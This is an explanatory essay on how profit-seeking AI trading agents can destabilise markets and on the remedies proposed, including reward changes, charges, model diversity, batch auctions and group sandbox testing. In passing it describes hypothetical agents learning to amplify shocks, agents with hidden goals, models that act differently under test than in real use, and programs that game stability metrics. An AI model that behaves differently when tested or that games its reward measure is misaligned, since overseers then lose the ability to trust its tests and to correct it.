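Order limits and halts restrict what a trading program can do but don't change its goal. If a quick sale is profitable and part of its cost falls on other people, the program will sell as fast as the limits allow. Economists call such a cost an externality, and the standard remedy is to make whoever causes it pay, as when a factory is charged for polluting a river. Aldridge and colleagues describe the tension between individual optimisation and collective stability as a central concern. Proposed ways to reduce it range from changing a program's reward to changing how exchanges match orders.

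### A cost that falls on other investors

The two objectives differ in whose money they count:

private: maximise E[own profit]

social: maximise E[own profit + everyone else's gains and losses]

"Everyone else" includes rival funds, the traders who buy what the firm sells, and companies that need a fair share price to raise money.

Suppose two funds each own 20,000 of the $10 shares from the earlier examples. The market has become more volatile, though nothing has happened to the company, and each fund would pay $3,000 to be rid of the risk. With λ at 0.00001, a fund that sells alone lowers the price by 20 cents and receives 10 cents less than $10 on average. That costs it $2,000, so it comes out $1,000 ahead. The other fund still owns its shares, which are now worth $4,000 less at the closing price. If both sell, the price falls by 40 cents, each fund loses $4,000 on the sale, and the $3,000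 benefit doesn't cover it. One fund's result is:

| | Other fund holds | Other fund sells |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | $0 | −$4,000 |
| Sell | $1,000 | −$1,000 |

Selling is better whatever the other fund does, so two programs that correctly maximise profit will both sell and both lose $1,000.

Not all of the $4,000 is a loss to society. If the share is still worth $10, a fund that can wait gets its money back when the price recovers, and anyone who buys at $9.80 gains what the seller gives up. Economists therefore don't usually treat a price change by itself as a harm. It becomes one when the low price causes further damage, for example when a lender forces a healthy fund to close, or a company cancels an investment because it can't sell new shares at a fair price.

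### Adding other people's losses to the reward

Many execution programs already have market impact in their reward, because ignoring it would cost their owners money. But they count only their own share of it. A sale of q shares costs the seller λq²/2 and lowers the value of H shares in other hands by λqH. In the example, that is $2,000 for the seller and $4,000 for the other fund. A developer could add the missing part:

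reward = own profit − w × losses caused to others

With a weight w above 0.25, each fund prefers to hold as long as the other one holds. But if the other fund is selling, holding costs $3,000 more than selling, while joining the sale costs the other fund only $2,000. For holding to be the better choice, the weight would have to exceed 1.5, which means the program would give more weight to its rival's money than to its owner's. A modest weight can therefore prevent a rush to sell, but it won't stop one that has already begun.

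No firm has much reason to be the first to adopt such a weight. If only one fund adopted a weight of 2, it would hold while its rival sold, and would lose $4,000 instead of $1,000. Its clients would presumably move their money to the rival.

Few experiments have tested such a reward. In *Profit Equitably* (2021), Kshama Dwarakanath, Svitlana Vyetrenko and Tucker Balch used reinforcement learning to train a simulated market maker, rewarding it for both its own profit and equal outcomes among small investors. It learned policies that lowered volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, for about the same profit. This is encouraging, but only one program was learning, in a market of simple simulated traders, and the added goal was fairness rather than stability. The experiment can't show whether these policies would survive competition from programs trained only for profit.

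The added term also has to account for the right people's interests. A program that values its rivals' profits as much as its own, and ignores everyone else's, has the same objective as a cartel. In the market with two informed speculators, it would buy 3,000 shares instead of 4,000 and leave the price less accurate. The price would also move less, so a developer could honestly call the addition a stability term.

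### Charging firms for the risk they impose

A charge solves the problem of going first because it applies to every firm. If each fund in the example had to pay $4,000 for a rapid sale, holding would be better whatever the other fund did.

The amount of the charge is hard to set. Suppose 100 funds, rather than two, own 20,000 shares each. One fund's sale would lower the value of the other 99 funds' shares by $396,000, twice what the seller receives. A charge equal to those paper losses would end trading. The charge should cover only the real damage, which depends on how many of the other funds have borrowed money. A regulator would have to estimate that before the crisis.

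Existing charges are less targeted. International rules require the world's most systemically important banks to hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. This surcharge is set for the whole bank, so it doesn't penalize an individual trading program for selling quickly, and it doesn't apply to hedge funds.

Better evidence comes from swing pricing, a rule under which a mutual fund lowers the price it pays departing investors when many leave at once, so that they bear the cost of selling assets to pay them. In the simulated fund run by Anand and colleagues, paying out 1 used up assets worth 1.25. If departing investors received only 0.80, they would use up exactly their own share. At a fund strength of θ = 0.6, staying would then pay 1.20 however many others left, and nobody would gain by leaving first. In a 2022 study of real corporate bond funds in the UK, Dunhong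 Jin and three colleagues found that swing pricing removed the advantage of leaving first and significantly reduced withdrawals in stressed periods. In calm periods the effect reversed, because the adjustments made the funds' returns more erratic. Extending the rule from withdrawals from one fund to everyone who sells a share would be much harder, because no single manager knows all the costs.

A charge can also block sales that would correct the price. Suppose the two funds learn that the share is worth only $9.75. A fund that sells alone receives $9.90 per share on average and avoids a loss of $3,000, and its sale moves the price most of the way to $9.75. The $4,000 charge is larger than the loss avoided, so it would prevent the sale and leave the price 25 cents too high.

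### Requiring different models

Regulators could instead limit how many firms rely on the same model, or lower capital requirements for firms that use an unusual one. In the earlier example, 100 funds whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.7 move the price by about 84 cents. If the correlation is 0.4 between funds with different models, dividing the funds equally among five models reduces the movement to 68 cents, and giving every fund its own model reduces it only to 64 cents. A rule that broke up a near-monopoly would therefore achieve most of the possible reduction. The remaining movement would persist because firms read the same news and learn from the same prices.

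Hall doubts that markets will produce this variety on their own. In his May 2024 speech, he suggests that human traders differ partly because none of them can take in everything, and that these differences make the market more resilient. He expects that once firms agree on the best design and their models can read all the available data, nobody will have a financial reason to fund an alternative. He borrows an idea from the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz, who found that natural ecosystems balance efficiency against spare capacity for absorbing shocks. This is only an analogy, and Hall calls his expectation an intuition. He also thinks AI may make markets more diverse at first and less so later, in which case early measurements showing diversity would not rule out a later decline.

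Concentration among suppliers is a related concern. American Banker's *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole* reports the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier's warning that if a few firms control AI technology, their outages will spread everywhere at once. A diversity rule would help with outages even if the models all made the same trades.

The main objection is that models with different names can still behave alike. Two of the models that Kim and colleagues studied came from different companies but gave the same wrong answers almost every time. A regulator would therefore have to compare the orders that models produce in identical situations. It would also be asking some firms to use a model they consider worse, at their clients' expense.

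### Auctions that make speed pay less

Changing an exchange's rules makes some harmful strategies less profitable without changing any trading program's objective. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them at the single price where supply equals demand.

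On a continuous exchange, a trader that receives news a ten-thousandth of a second before its rivals can reach outdated quotes first every time. If the exchange instead holds ten auctions a second, that lead matters only when the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which happens one time in a thousand. Otherwise, fast traders compete on price. Market makers therefore lose less to faster traders and can offer better quotes. Spoofing also becomes riskier if the exchange hides orders until each auction ends, because a misleading order must then remain unfilled through at least one auction before anyone sees it.

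There is good evidence that races to trade first make trading more expensive. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill analysed messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade. They found about one race per minute in each large UK share, typically decided within 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up about 20% of trading volume, and eliminating them would cut the cost of liquidity by an estimated 17%. The evidence that auctions would help comes mostly from models. In a 2013 simulation, Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman found that periodic auctions eliminated the profits from speed and made trading more efficient, but the simulated traders followed simple rules. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years and switched to continuous trading in 2020, so it evidently saw advantages in continuous trading.

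The auctions would change little for language-model agents. The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash made a decision every four minutes, enough time for 2,400 such auctions. The two funds would receive the same price if they sold in the same auction, but either could still sell an hour before the other.

### Hall's two imaginary traders

Hall's 2024 speech is the fullest official account of how profit-seeking neural networks might conflict with market stability. He describes two hypothetical trading programs. One of them, "Val", estimates what assets are worth and buys the undervalued ones. It earns more than human traders, draws capital away from them and makes prices more accurate. But as more money follows the same strategy, firms have to borrow more to maintain their returns, and an unfamiliar shock can then hit them all at once. Hall compares this to Long-Term Capital Management,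 the hedge fund that needed a rescue in 1998.

The trading system "Flo" predicts what other traders will do, so it might sell an asset that is already too cheap because it expects more selling. It might also learn to amplify shocks for profit, a possibility the Bank of England has raised too. Nobody would see this behaviour on an ordinary day.

Hall suggests training Flo with a method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, in which a model judges its own output against written principles and learns from the result. Flo's principles would be the regulator's rule book. He says regulators or exchanges could require this, but questions the need, since managers already have to make their algorithms comply. Firms would have to adapt the rules to their own models and keep repeating the training, because a network can lose what it learned earlier when it is trained on something new. Hall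 also says it is safer to use deep learning to find trading signals and leave the trading to simpler programs, which he understands some firms already do.

The method worked on language models. A network that takes in order-book data and returns an order size can't take written rules as input, so its developer would have to turn the rules into rewards and would face the same problem of imperfect detectors as with spoofing. Rules also address only part of the gap between private and social objectives. They prohibit much of what Flo might do, but they don't prohibit a fund from selling because volatility has risen.

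*BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point. He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 at a quantitative finance seminar hosted by Deutsche Bank, listed in etnet's *《外圍焦點》英倫銀行金融政策委員會委員發表講話* (2026). The accountability he called for there helps when an agent fails its owner, but both agents in the two-fund example serve their owners perfectly.

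### Aligning and testing agents as a group

The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* quotes a warning that agents' objectives might "drift from original goals or public policy objectives". These are separate failures. Training or new data can make an agent drift from its original goal, but an agent that hasn't drifted can still conflict with public policy if its goal never took that policy into account.

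Anand and colleagues propose "multi-agent alignment" for this second problem. They aim to align the behaviour of the whole group as well as aligning each agent with its owner. In their simulated fund, when θ is 0.6, an agent that expects the other 29 to withdraw serves its investor best by withdrawing too. If all 30 reason this way, each receives 1 instead of 1.20, and the 20 investors who never had a choice are left with 0.75. Testing the agents individually would find no fault, because each one serves its investor best given its expectations.

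Hall therefore recommends testing trading networks together in a sandbox, a simulated market cut off from the real one. He adds three requirements that ordinary stress tests don't meet. Testers should search for the scenarios a network handles worst, because a tiny change in prices can reverse its decision. Besides checking whether the network loses money, they should look for hidden goals that would lead it to amplify a shock. And they should keep testing, because a network may lose what it learned in training or change in response to other agents.

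In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a single agent did little harm but 400 caused a crash, which supports the case for testing agents in groups. The Bank of England and its partners are building a simulated market, Project Logos, which is a step toward such tests.

A research simulation is still far from usable as an approval test. Firms keep their models secret, so a supervisor would have to run the models itself and keep them confidential. Twenty models can form more than a million different groups, and every update to a model creates new groups to test. The result also depends on the agents' holdings and debts, which change daily. Breeden has pointed to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, and a trading agent that did so could pass the test.

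Others want to test the underlying models. Brunnermeier would like bank regulators to be able to evaluate major new AI models before release. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has called for more extensive testing before and after release. Testing models is more practical than testing trading agents, because there are far fewer models, and it might reveal a weakness that thousands of agents share. But it would miss problems that come from the agents' prompts, data and positions.

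### What a stability rule should measure

All of these proposals need a definition of stability, and steady prices are a poor one. If bad news lowers a share's value from $10 to $9.50, the price ought to fall by 50 cents. If trading programs didn't sell, the price might stay at $9.90, and an investor who bought 1,000 shares at that price would lose $400 when it later fell to $9.50. Hall's definition is better because it calls a system stable if it absorbs shocks and unstable if it amplifies them. By that definition, a fall to $9.50 is consistent with stability, while a fall to $9 followed by a recovery would show that the market had amplified the bad news.

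In a simulation, researchers can measure the gap between price and fundamental value because they set the value themselves. A regulator doesn't know the fundamental value and must use a substitute measure, such as how much of a price fall reverses within the hour. A learning program rewarded for small reversals could score well by selling again whenever the price began to recover. If the measure were the number of shares on offer, a market maker could post large offers all day and withdraw them when someone needed to trade. More generally, Hall points out that a network will optimize whatever measure is in its reward, even after the measure has stopped representing what people wanted. Banks have done something similar without machine learning. Economists at the European Central Bank and the Bank for International Settlements found that some large banks shrank certain activities at year-end,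 when regulators measured their systemic importance, and expanded them afterwards.

A rule shared by all firms can also create the similarity it is supposed to guard against. Jon Danielsson and colleagues at the London School of Economics made this argument in 2001 about bank rules based on a shared measure of risk. An equivalent rule for trading programs would require a reward scaled by volatility, which leads them to shrink their positions when prices swing more. If the twenty funds from the first section, with 5,000 shares each, all had to follow this rule and volatility doubled, each would sell half its shares. The combined sale of 50,000 shares would lower the price by 50 cents, which would raise volatility again.

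Regulators could reduce this danger by specifying the result they want and letting each firm choose its own method, much as Hall proposes for the rule book. They would then have to judge twenty methods instead of one, and would rely on firms to choose different ones.
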